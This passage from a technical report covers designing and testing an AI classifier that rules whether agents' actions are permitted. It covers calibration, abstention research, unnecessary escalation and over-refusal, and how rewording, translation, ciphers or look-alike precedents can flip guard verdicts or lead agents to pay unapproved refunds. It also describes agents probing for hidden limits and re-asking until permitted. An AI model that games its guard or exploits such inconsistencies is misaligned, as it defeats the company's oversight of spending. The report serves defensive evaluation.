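| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 8.3% | 27.5% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.0% | 8.7% | 29.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% | 82.1% |
| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 92.7% |

The small models executed about half or more of the steps they should have asked about. The larger models did better, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still executed more than a quarter of these steps. Llama-3.2-3B had a low over-ask rate only because it rarely asked about anything.

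Safety Sentry is a version of Qwen3.5-4B trained on thousands of steps labelled in the same way as the test, which raised its accuracy from 52% to 91%. The other models had only a prompt. On the email service, Safety Sentry's lead over Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 18 points to under five, and it stopped to ask on 16.5% of the steps it should have executed, compared with 11.5% for Opus. Its under-ask rate ranged from 5.5% to 14.7% when the model and software running the agents were changed. The threshold of τ = 0.68 was chosen using the test results, but a threshold of 0.65 chosen on separate data did equally well.

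The study did not test newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so its figures for large models are out of date. An operator should rerun the comparison before deciding to train its own small model.

Even low over-ask rates can use up a lot of review time. If 9,000 of the 10,000 daily requests should be permitted, a classifier with Safety Sentry's rate would escalate about 450 of them unnecessarily. A classifier with Claude Opus 4.7's rate would escalate about 1,200, enough to occupy all 20 reviewers.

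The threshold τ that minimised the sum of the two error rates varied by service, from 0.78 for password management to 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for customer support tickets. The right answer also depends on what the user has said before, since a user can approve routine changes in advance or demand to be asked about them. On steps where a note about the user's preferences changed the right answer, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 72.5% without the note to 56.5% with it, while Safety Sentry's barely changed.

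### Ruling with a stated doubt

Besides giving a plain ruling or escalating, the classifier can rule "permitted" and attach a flag describing the doubt and how the agent should handle it. The flag means that the classifier may have misread the rule, whereas a conditional ruling depends on a stated fact.

A flag is useful if it leads to a cheap precaution. Suppose the shelving supplier allows free cancellation for a week. The agent orders on those terms, and the finance department decides once, for all the flagged orders of that week, whether delivery counts towards the limit. A wrong permission now costs 5 instead of 20, because the agent can cancel. If the agent's extra work and its share of the finance department's time cost 0.3, the flagged ruling has an expected cost of

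0.3 + 0.10 × 5 = 0.8

That is less than the expected loss of 1 for escalation or 2 for a plain permission. If the agent could not cancel, a wrong permission would still carry a loss of 20, and the flag would only add to the expected loss of 2. The classifier should then escalate.

Flagging also makes sense when the agent can't wait for a reviewer or when reviewers would judge the question no better than the classifier. The classifier can also flag a "forbidden" ruling to show the agent that applying for approval is worthwhile.

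"Permitted, 90% confident" is not enough, because the agent can't do anything with the number. An agent under pressure to finish its task will simply read the first word. A flag for the shelving order could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Ruling | Permitted |
| Doubtful point | Whether the $10,000 limit includes delivery charges |
| What would reverse the ruling | A decision that it does, which would bring this order to $10,200 |
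| Precaution | Order with free cancellation, and don't pay before the finance department decides |
| Who decides, and when | Finance department, by Friday |
| If the decision is unfavourable | Cancel the order, or apply for approval |

Safety Sentry already attaches a reason and a question to each "ask", so a model can produce part of this text. But the operator should not rely on the agent to follow the text. The ordering system can check that the order allows cancellation and hold the payment until Friday.

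*Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) also describes a classifier that separates warnings from permissions. It diagnoses what is wrong with some material and separately decides whether the agent may act, so an agent can save a phishing email for an authorised investigation even though the classifier labels the email as harmful. If the score for allowing an action is below 0.55, the system asks a human. But when the system runs without supervision, "ask" stops the action just as "block" does. An operator whose agents work overnight would therefore benefit more from a flag with a safe precaution than from an escalation that nobody reads until morning.

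A flagged ruling still counts as a ruling, and its errors count towards selective risk. Otherwise an operator could attach a flag to every doubtful permission and report only the errors in the rest. To find out whether flagged permissions are wrong more often, the finance department can check a random sample of flagged and unflagged ones. If 10% of the flagged permissions are wrong and 1% of the others, the flags identify real doubt. If the two rates are about the same, agents are taking precautions for no reason.

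## Getting a usable report of doubt from a language model

Every threshold in the previous section depends on *p*, the classifier's estimate of the chance that an act is permitted. The operator has to get this number from a language model, check that it is reliable, and find out what the doubt is about, because two requests with the same *p* may need different responses.

### Three sources of doubt

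| Source of doubt | In the shelving order | What resolves it |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know the rule | Nobody gave the classifier the company's purchasing policy | Supplying the policy |
| The facts are missing | The request leaves out the delivery charge | Asking the agent, or looking up the supplier's quote |
| The rule doesn't settle the case | The company has never decided whether delivery counts | A decision by the finance department |

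More knowledge removes only the first kind of doubt. A stronger model that has read the whole policy still can't know a delivery charge that nobody reported, or settle a point that the finance department has never decided.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large set of tests of whether models decline to answer when they should, separates the last two kinds in a way an operator can copy. It classes a question as "underspecified context" if more details would make it answerable, and as "answer unknown" if no details would. The classifier can therefore check whether any further fact about the order would decide the matter. If so, it should ask for that fact; otherwise, the request should go to whoever owns the rule.

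A single probability combines all three kinds of doubt. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), language models have no mechanism for distinguishing their own lack of knowledge from ambiguity in the question. The operator should therefore make the classifier quote the clause it relies on, name any missing fact, and describe any reading of the clause that would reverse the ruling. Ordinary software can check that the quoted clause is in the policy.

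### Four ways to measure doubt

**Token probabilities.** A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every possible token before it picks one. If the classifier's answer has to start with "permitted" or "forbidden", the operator can read those two probabilities directly. If they are 72% and 8%, with the rest spread over other words, *p* is 72 ÷ (72 + 8) = 90%. This takes almost no extra computation, but some providers don't reveal the probabilities. It also works badly when the model reasons at length before answering, because the answer then mostly repeats the conclusion of the reasoning. Its probability can be close to 100% even if the model went back and forth before reaching that conclusion.

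The operator can ask the model to state its confidence, which works with any model. But the model generates that answer the same way it generates any other text, and a well-argued request from an agent might raise the stated confidence.

**Agreement among samples.** The operator runs the same request ten times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and counts how often each ruling appears. Disagreement can expose an unreliable answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Agreement is less informative, because repeating a request can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. When they asked the same model how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, though the right answer is 1. Ten samples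 also cost ten times as much as one.

Developers can teach a model to abstain by adding "ask" or "I don't know" to its possible answers and training it on labelled examples, as Safety Sentry did. This training may help less with unfamiliar kinds of request.

Whichever method the operator picks, it should hide the confidence score from the requesting agent. If the score falls from 99% to 60% as the gap between two orders nears a hidden limit, an agent probing for that limit would find it even faster than it would from rulings alone.

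### Calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. In the same way, a classifier is calibrated if its rulings at 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Suppose the finance director checks 200 rulings:

| Confidence | Rulings | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 85 | 85% | 10 points |
| 80% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 0 points |
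| 60% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 10 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and gives each one weight according to the number of rulings behind it:

(100 × 10 + 60 × 0 + 40 × 10) ÷ 200 = 7 points

The overconfidence in the top row could do real harm, even if seven points sounds tolerable. Suppose those 100 rulings were all "permitted". Under the penalties used earlier (20 for a wrong permission, 1 for an escalation), permitting at 95% confidence looks no worse than asking. At the true rate of 85%, permitting has an expected penalty of 15% × 20 = 3, three times the penalty for asking.

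A calibrated number can also be useless. The classifier got 153 of the 200 rulings right, so if it had reported 76.5% confidence every time, its calibration error would have been zero. But the operator could not have used that number to pick out the doubtful requests.

Poor calibration is fairly easy to repair. Kalai and colleagues explain that pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, tends to produce calibrated probabilities, because a miscalibrated model could predict better just by rescaling them. Later training can undo this. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. An operator can improve calibration by rescaling the probabilities using a set of its own checked rulings. Rescaling doesn't change which cases the classifier is more confident about, so it can't help a classifier that is as confident when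 it is wrong as when it is right.

### Models that use their confidence

An operator might instead hope to let the model decide when to abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence affects that decision. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each and measured its confidence from the token probabilities. The raw probabilities were far too high, and the correction they needed would turn 99% into about 75% on a question with two possible answers.

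In a second round, GPT-4o was given the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that it was "better to be safe than sorry". It abstained on 56.6% of them. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would abstain on far better than their difficulty did. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Around that point, the chance of abstaining fell gradually, by about 12 percentage points for each extra 10 points of confidence.

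Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B, an open model whose internal activity they could alter, to show that confidence causes abstention. They found the difference between its activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while the model answered new questions. The model abstained 7.0% of the time when they boosted confidence most and 66.5% of the time when they reduced it most.

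This is good evidence that confidence matters, but GPT-4o's abstentions were not very useful. Abstaining reduced its wrong answers from 363 to 134, but also its right answers from 637 to 300. Its error rate on the questions it answered fell only from 36% to 31%, even though it declined to answer more than half of the full set. The corrected confidence was a much better guide. On the questions used to fit the correction, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 90% of the time. An operator who ranked the questions by corrected confidence and kept the top 43% would probably have avoided far more of the errors.

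In the last part of the study, the researchers varied a confidence threshold stated in the prompt, such as "more than 70% confident". The models abstained more at higher thresholds, but they followed the thresholds loosely. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it was already abstaining half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Gemma erred in the other direction and hardly abstained until the researchers tried 20 rewordings of the prompt and picked the most effective one. They left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it had abstained on only 4% of questions when free to choose.

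### Models that ignore the price of an error

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, seem to contradict this. They told ten models, with no extra training, that a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost λ points and abstaining scored zero. Answering then pays only if the model's confidence is at least

λ ÷ (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the model needs 50% confidence to justify answering. At 9 it needs 90%, and at 100 it needs 99%. The questions came from a school maths test and two much harder sets, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. As the penalty rose to 100, the models still answered nearly every question, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

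Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' own choices and applied the formula to their stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, every model's score improved at penalties of 10 or more. On a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano rose from −0.69 to almost zero and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17. But every score was still negative, so a program that abstained on every question would have beaten all ten models. The stated confidence was too high. Its calibration error on that exam ranged from 47 to 85 points, compared with 6 to 54 on GPQA Diamond.

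The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Kumaran and colleagues gave the models a threshold, or at least a listed option to abstain and a strong hint to use it. Wang and colleagues gave only the penalty, so the models had to work out the threshold themselves. The most likely explanation is that models can roughly compare their confidence with a threshold but don't derive one from the penalty for a mistake. This remains a conjecture, because the studies also used different models and questions, and nobody has yet varied only the wording of the rule. Gemma and Llama fit it imperfectly, since both mostly kept answering under some of Kumaran's prompts.

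An operator can act without waiting for the explanation. In both studies, the model was bad at deciding when to abstain. It should report a number, and ordinary code should correct that number using checked rulings and compare it with the thresholds.

### Where the signal gets lost

Research on the inner workings of models suggests why they answer when they shouldn't. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using three sets of questions that mix answerable and unanswerable ones. Just before a model wrote its first word, they compared its score for the most likely word to begin an answer with its score for the most likely word to begin an abstention. The difference, which they call the margin, predicted whether the model would answer or abstain 97.6% of the time.

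The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models did carry information about which questions they couldn't answer. But the margin still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues traced the margin to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. Components in the earlier layers push towards an answer, and later ones push against it, often too weakly to change the outcome. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain.

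Strengthening the cautious components doesn't fix this. Even amplifying them a thousandfold left the models answering about as many unanswerable questions as before. A small separate network did better by reading the activity of these components and deciding itself whether the model should answer. It was right 12.2 points more often than the margin and wrongly abstained 2.5 times less often. The gains carried over to question sets it had not trained on and were reproduced on models of 27 to 35 billion parameters. An operator that runs an open model could build such a network, but one that rents a model through an interface can't see the components and has to rely on the model's output.

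### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame much of the guessing on how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, and "I don't know" earns none, so a model always scores better on average by guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers who tune models to do well on such tests will tend to produce models that guess.

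To discourage guessing, Kalai and colleagues propose deducting *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer and stating the threshold *t* in the instructions. With *t* at 0.75, the deduction is 3 points (the paper misprints it as 2), and guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% confident. Wang and colleagues used the same scoring rule but left out the threshold. The argument about incentives is sound, but Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under the new scoring to see how much the guessing would fall.

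Scoring is only part of the explanation. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of such facts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model fresh from pretraining will get at least about 20% of them wrong. A company's $10,000 limit is a fact of this kind, and it probably appears nowhere in the training data. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes another cause. Developers train models on human ratings, and people prefer answers that agree with them. This is a problem for a classifier because nearly all its users hope to hear "permitted".

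An operator can make the same scoring mistake when it chooses a classifier. Suppose two candidates each handle 1,000 requests, and a wrong prohibition costs 4:

| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Escalations | 0 | 150 |
| Wrong permissions | 20 | 5 |
| Wrong prohibitions | 20 | 5 |
| Right rulings | 960 | 840 |
| Total cost | 480 | 270 |

The first classifier wins by 12 points on a test that counts right answers, yet it costs the company nearly twice as much.

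### What reasoning training does

AbstentionBench has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of them by deleting information needed to solve maths and science problems. They tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Model size made almost no difference, as Llama 3.1 abstained about equally well with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

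Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on maths, where the training had improved their accuracy. When a question lacked necessary information, they often invented it. Sometimes they expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy further but left its abstention unchanged or worse. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training is the cause, because it rewards right answers on problems that always have one.

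A prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, with little increase in needless abstentions. The models tested are now old, and the 24% comes from only two of them, so an operator shouldn't assume that it applies to a current model. The method for making questions is still useful. The operator can take past requests that the finance department has decided, delete the deciding fact from each, and count how often the classifier asks for the fact instead of inventing it. This directly tests for the second source of doubt, where models most needed testing, since they generally did well on questions with no known answer and badly on those with missing details. On one set of medical questions with missing details, they almost never abstained.

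### Leading models in late 2026

The most current comparison is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge by an independent firm that evaluates models. It asks 3,000 questions in six fields, one of which is law. Its "hallucination rate" is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate leaves out every question the model got right. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, its hallucination rate is 50%, although it got only 20% of the questions wrong. Its selective risk is 20 ÷ 80 = 25%.

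At the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. At maximum effort, Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50% in late October, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% in November.

A model with a high rate can still know a great deal. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, the best result on the list. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it got about 22% wrong and left only about 10% unanswered or half answered. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. For a classifier that is given the company's policy, Carbon's tendency to decline is probably more useful than Fable's extra knowledge.

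These figures also show that models can improve at abstaining without losing knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro led the first version of the test a year earlier, despite a rate of 88%. The questions have changed since then, but hardly enough to explain a fall to 11%. Artificial Analysis now counts a low hallucination rate separately in its overall ranking of models, which is the sort of change Kalai and colleagues asked for, though accuracy still has twice the weight.

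An operator comparing models' hallucination rates should check that the rates come from the same test. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% a few hours later. Artificial Analysis' figure for the same model was 51%.

### When the rule has no settled answer

Nearly all this evidence comes from questions with a known answer or a missing detail. The law questions in AA-Omniscience test factual recall, and Wang and colleagues used only answers they could verify. These results therefore apply reasonably well to a classifier that has not learned a rule, and AbstentionBench's results apply to one that lacks a fact. Both are much weaker evidence of whether a classifier can detect that a rule leaves a case open.

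AbstentionBench comes closest to testing how a model handles a gap in a spending rule, because it includes moral dilemmas and other questions that depend on personal views. Qwen 2.5 32B, its best model overall, handled subjective questions unevenly. But a model might well treat a gap in a spending rule differently, since a finance department could settle it tomorrow and no such authority exists for a moral dilemma.

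An operator can test a classifier's reports of doubt on its own past cases. Of the 40 past requests about paired orders, the unsettled cases are the nine on which the two finance managers disagreed. A good classifier should be unsure about those nine and confident about most of the other 31. If it marks ten requests as unsettled and seven of them are among the nine, it has found 78% of the unsettled cases and raised three false alarms. Forty cases are too few to set a threshold, so the operator should collect several hundred.

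The company should also include the managers' disagreements in the data used to train or calibrate the classifier. If it uses only one manager's decisions, the classifier will learn that manager's habits and report high confidence on questions the company has never settled.

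## Testing whether the same question gets the same response

A classifier can report its doubt accurately and still permit an order on Monday, then decline to rule on an identical order on Tuesday. In a chatbot this is a nuisance, because each user sees only one conversation and can ask a follow-up question, but a classifier applies one set of rules to many agents. If two agents describe the same pair of orders and only one gets permission, the company can't explain the difference. Finance staff won't respect rulings they can't predict, and any inconsistency helps an agent that keeps asking until it gets the answer it wants.

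### Asking again in the same words

Language models usually choose words with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable word. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent each of 876 harmful requests 20 times to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, using four temperatures and five random seeds. A larger model labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full help. For 32% of the requests, the label changed at least once.

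Larsen then had Claude 3.5 Haiku label the responses of four small models. The share of requests with a change was 18.4% for Gemma 3 12B, 26.3% for Qwen 2.5 7B, 27.3% for Llama and 27.7% for Qwen 3 8B. Many of these changes were only between a refusal and partial help. Counting partial help as a refusal cut the average from 24.9% to 11.4%.

Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The result still changed across the five seeds for between 5% and 12% of requests, compared with 13% to 24% at temperature 1. Larsen attributes the remaining changes partly to rounding differences in the hardware and partly to the labelling model, which gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 requests where Qwen 2.5 had written five identical responses. An operator can avoid labelling errors by making the classifier choose its response from a fixed list.

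Copyright requests were by far the least stable. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses agreed, while at least 16 agreed for every request about self-harm. A conduct classifier will probably also be least consistent where the rule is unclear, as with the delivery charge on the shelving order.

### Asking in different words

The closest evidence comes from permission classifiers, which researchers also call guards. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, ran 19 guards on 1,220 recorded steps. They reworded the user's instruction and left the agent's history and proposed action unchanged. As a control, they changed only the spacing, which altered 12.7% of the verdicts of one guard, gpt-oss-120b, and none of Gemini 3.8 Flash's.

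Rewording the instruction in English changed few verdicts beyond that noise. The increase was at most 1.4 percentage points for any general-purpose model and 3.5 points for ShieldAgent, a model built to judge agents. Translation had a larger effect, and ShieldAgent changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the instruction was in Swahili. The changes were concentrated in a few instructions. After one request for a Paris hotel was translated into Turkish, another guard blocked 92% of the steps in that task, up from 12%.

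Gemini was perfectly consistent because it used only the recorded steps, and it gave the same verdicts even when the researchers removed the user's instruction. An advisory classifier has no such record, so the agent's wording may well affect its verdicts more.

*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) reports much larger effects. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of a set of harmful requests but only 23% of their variants, and the refusal rate of the reasoning model o4-mini fell from 94% to 75%. The variants include ciphers, translations and persuasive framings, which are harsher tests than ordinary paraphrases, but an agent could use any of them.

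In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) built a set of about 10,000 prompts by paraphrasing each of 2,000 harmless but risky-looking requests five times. For every prompt a model refused, they found the five most similar prompts it had accepted. They scored how differently the model processed the refused prompt and each accepted one, using the meanings of the words, the probabilities the model assigned to those words, and how predictable the whole text was to the model. The average score is the "confusion index", its spread across refusals is the "confusion depth", and the share of refusals that score at least 0.75 is the "confusion rate".

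| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Confusion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.1% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 29.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 40.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 6.1% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused equally often, but their confusion rates differed a hundredfold, so an operator can't infer consistency from how often a classifier declines. Confusion rates are an indirect measure, though. The accepted prompts can come from a different set of paraphrases, and the rate rises when the model processes two prompts more differently, which is a reason to doubt that the prompts are equivalent. It is simpler to count how often paraphrases of one request get different responses.

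Rewording the rules can also change the verdict. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had models judge agents' conduct under a written safety policy, then reworded the policy. Three people confirmed that its meaning was unchanged. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, after subtracting the changes that occurred when the same prompt was repeated. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no such effect, although its verdicts differed between runs of an identical prompt 6.3% of the time.

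The ranking of the judges depended on the policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected of the four small models under one policy and the most affected under another. The operator should therefore test a classifier on the company's own rules rather than rely on published scores alone, and repeat the test whenever someone edits the text, even if only the wording changes.

### When the option to decline creates abstentions

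A classifier might also decline simply because declining is an available response. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three commercial models 1,000 true-or-false logic questions, each with a definite answer, and varied the response options.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| "True" and "False" only | 62% to 88% right, depending on the model and question set |
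| "Unknown" added | Models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points |
| The same three options, lettered A to C | Little difference |
| "Unknown" replaced by an unrelated word, such as "Cerulean" | Almost as many abstentions |
| "Unknown" removed again, for questions on which a model had abstained | About 66% right, against 50% for guessing |

One model explained that it was choosing "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The result in the last row is less damning than it looks. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, then

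*k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 2 = 0.66

and *k* is 0.32. On that simple assumption, the models knew the answer in about a third of the cases where they had abstained, and had good reason to abstain in the rest. The effect almost disappeared on multiple-choice exams, so it also depends on the kind of question.

Ling and colleagues then repeated the questions on which a model had abstained. In 66.1% of cases it abstained all three times. If each repeat had been an independent draw at the model's overall abstention rate, that figure would have been 8.2%, so the abstentions are not random noise. But repetition can't show whether the doubt is real, because a model that habitually picks the extra option would also abstain repeatedly.

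An operator can test whether a classifier declines unnecessarily by running requests whose correct ruling is already settled, with and without the option to decline. Suppose the classifier gets 95 of 100 right when it has to rule, and declines 20 of the same 100 when it is allowed to. It would have got at most five of those 20 wrong, so at least 15 of the abstentions were unnecessary.

### How totals stay stable while single cases change

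In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how models word their refusals, for example whether they apologise or criticise the request. They collected responses from 13 models a second time, with a partly different set of harmful prompts, and each model's habits hardly changed, which seems at first to contradict the evidence of instability. The correlation between the two collections was 0.977, and the average difference in how often a feature appeared was 3.37 percentage points, or 3.04 points on the 138 prompts that both collections shared.

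These figures are rates over all of a model's refusals, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a classifier always gives the same ruling on 900 of 1,000 requests, and permits each of the other 100 half the time. The number it permits will usually stay within about 10 of its average, or one percentage point. Yet any two runs will disagree on about 50 requests, and after five runs about 94 of the 100 will have received both rulings.

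In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a model called Jev marked chemistry answers against a list of criteria five times. Its accuracy varied little across the runs, with a standard deviation of 0.36 points, but 2.9% of its individual verdicts changed at least once. Every change occurred where the model's average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6.

None of these studies measured how often a classifier switches between ruling and declining on the same question of conduct. Most of them count refusals to help with something harmful, which are closer to "forbidden" than to "I can't tell". The guards and policy judges did assess conduct, but they had only two possible verdicts. Ling and colleagues measured real abstentions, but on logic puzzles. An operator therefore has to measure how often its own classifier switches.

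### A test procedure

The operator starts with past requests, some that the classifier permits and some that it forbids. For each one, a person who knows purchasing writes a new version from a list of the facts, without seeing the original wording. A language model writes four more. This model should be different from the one that runs the classifier, which may handle its own phrasing more easily. If agents write in several languages, some versions should be translations.

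Someone then has to check that each version still describes the same case. Weng and colleagues required three people to agree on every rewording, and 97% passed the first time. If staff time is short, the operator can check only the versions that changed a ruling, since a paraphrase that accidentally altered a fact is likely to be among them.

The classifier answers each version of the question three times, in separate sessions. Comparing the three responses to the original wording with each other shows how often responses change from repetition alone. Comparing them with the responses to the reworded versions gives a second rate, and subtracting the first rate from the second gives the effect of wording. Without that subtraction, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked like the judge most sensitive to rewording in Weng and colleagues' study, although most of the variation in its responses was noise.

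The operator should calculate separate rates for "permitted" rulings that become non-rulings and for "forbidden" ones that do. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), paraphrasing reversed the labels of six guard models on less than 1% of the texts they had confidently rated safe, but on 36% to 75% of those they had confidently rated unsafe. A purchasing classifier's results might look like this:

| Original ruling | Declined after rewording | Declined on a plain repeat | Effect of wording |
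|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | 6% | 2% | 4 points |
| Forbidden | 11% | 2% | 9 points |

A combined figure of 8.5% would hide that rewording is much more likely to turn a prohibition into an open question. An agent trying to place a forbidden order would benefit from such a change if it may use its own judgement after a non-ruling. Changes from "forbidden" to "permitted" need a third rate, which should be close to zero.

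**Sample size.** Suppose the operator expects about 5% of rulings to change and wants to know the rate to within 2 points, with 95% confidence. For independent comparisons, the number it needs is

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 456

Results for five versions of one request are correlated, because a request that is sensitive to one rewording is often sensitive to others. The usual correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions per request and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With five versions and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2. The operator then needs about 1,000 comparisons, or 200 requests with five versions each.

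The test needs 200 permitted requests and 200 forbidden ones. With six wordings of each, including the original, and three runs per wording, that makes 7,200 calls to the classifier. The correlation of 0.3 is a guess, and the Turkish hotel request suggests it could be higher. A small pilot should replace the guess with an estimate. Estimating the effect of wording to the same precision takes a somewhat larger sample, because the rate from plain repeats is also uncertain.

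### Majority votes

The simplest remedy is to run each request several times and return the most common response. If the classifier permits an order 80% of the time, a majority of three runs permits it 90% of the time, and a majority of five 94%. Voting doesn't help when the classifier is evenly split, so the operator should treat a close vote as an abstention.

Lowering the temperature may work as well as taking a vote, with fewer responses. In Larsen's tests of Llama 3.1 8B, a single response at temperature 0 matched the majority of five 98.7% of the time, compared with 94.8% for a vote of three at temperature 1. But if a setting always produces the same response to a doubtful request, it hides the doubt without resolving it.

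Voting can make the effect of wording worse. Suppose one version of a request gets permission 80% of the time and an equivalent version 30%. With a majority vote of five responses, those rates become 94% and 16%, so the gap grows from 50 points to 78. Mittal took the majority of three responses to every prompt and still found the large drops in refusals. It is better to spread the votes over several rewordings, so that no single phrasing decides the result.

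### Standard forms

If every agent fills in the form described earlier, two agents with the same facts submit the same request, so differences in tone, language and order can't affect the ruling. Each form should cover a single act, because the guards' largest swings often came from long instructions that listed several tasks.

A form helps only if agents fill it in consistently. One agent may enter an order as $9,800, while another includes delivery and enters the same order as $10,200. If a language model converts free text into the form, the entries it produces may change with the wording, just as a ruling would. The operator can run the same paraphrases through the conversion and count how often any field changes. A box for unusual facts will still be sensitive to wording, so the operator should separately test requests that use it.

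### Reusing earlier rulings

A classifier could also look up how it ruled on the same facts before, as courts do to treat similar cases alike. But a language model shown an earlier approval may copy it without checking whether the new case is the same.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, tested this with small models that worked through queues of ten items. For each item, the model could act, skip or ask the user. In one type of queue, refunds above a limit needed a manager's approval. The seventh refund was over the limit and had no approval. The third was either an ordinary refund or a look-alike that was also over the limit but had approval, so paying it was correct.

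Having the look-alike in the queue made all 13 models more likely to pay the unapproved refund or make the equivalent mistake in other queues. The share of runs without a violation fell from 94.5% to 47.1% for Nemotron-3.5, the worst affected, and from 99.5% to 76.6% for Qwen3.5-9B. For Qwen3.8-27B it fell by only about one percentage point. The effect persisted at temperature 0, so random word choice does not explain it.

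To find the cause, Tian and colleagues edited the record to show that the model had skipped the look-alike. The model then became more likely to skip the restricted item too, which suggests that it was repeating its own earlier action. When they asked models for a verdict before such a payment or deletion, most wrote that it was allowed.

Some remedies worked better than others. Writing each item's status next to it removed at least 87% of the effect. Having the model judge each item again without the history worked for six of seven models, but made them ask the user more often. Telling the model to check each item's status worked in one experiment and failed in another. Training on the decisions of a less affected model brought the share of runs without a violation to nearly 100% in all 11 models trained this way.

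These models were small and ran the main tests with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so a larger classifier may be less susceptible. But the purchasing case is uncomfortably similar. On Monday the classifier permits a $12,000 order that a manager has approved. On Tuesday an agent asks about another $12,000 order from the same supplier, and the request differs only in the approval field, which shows that no manager has approved it.

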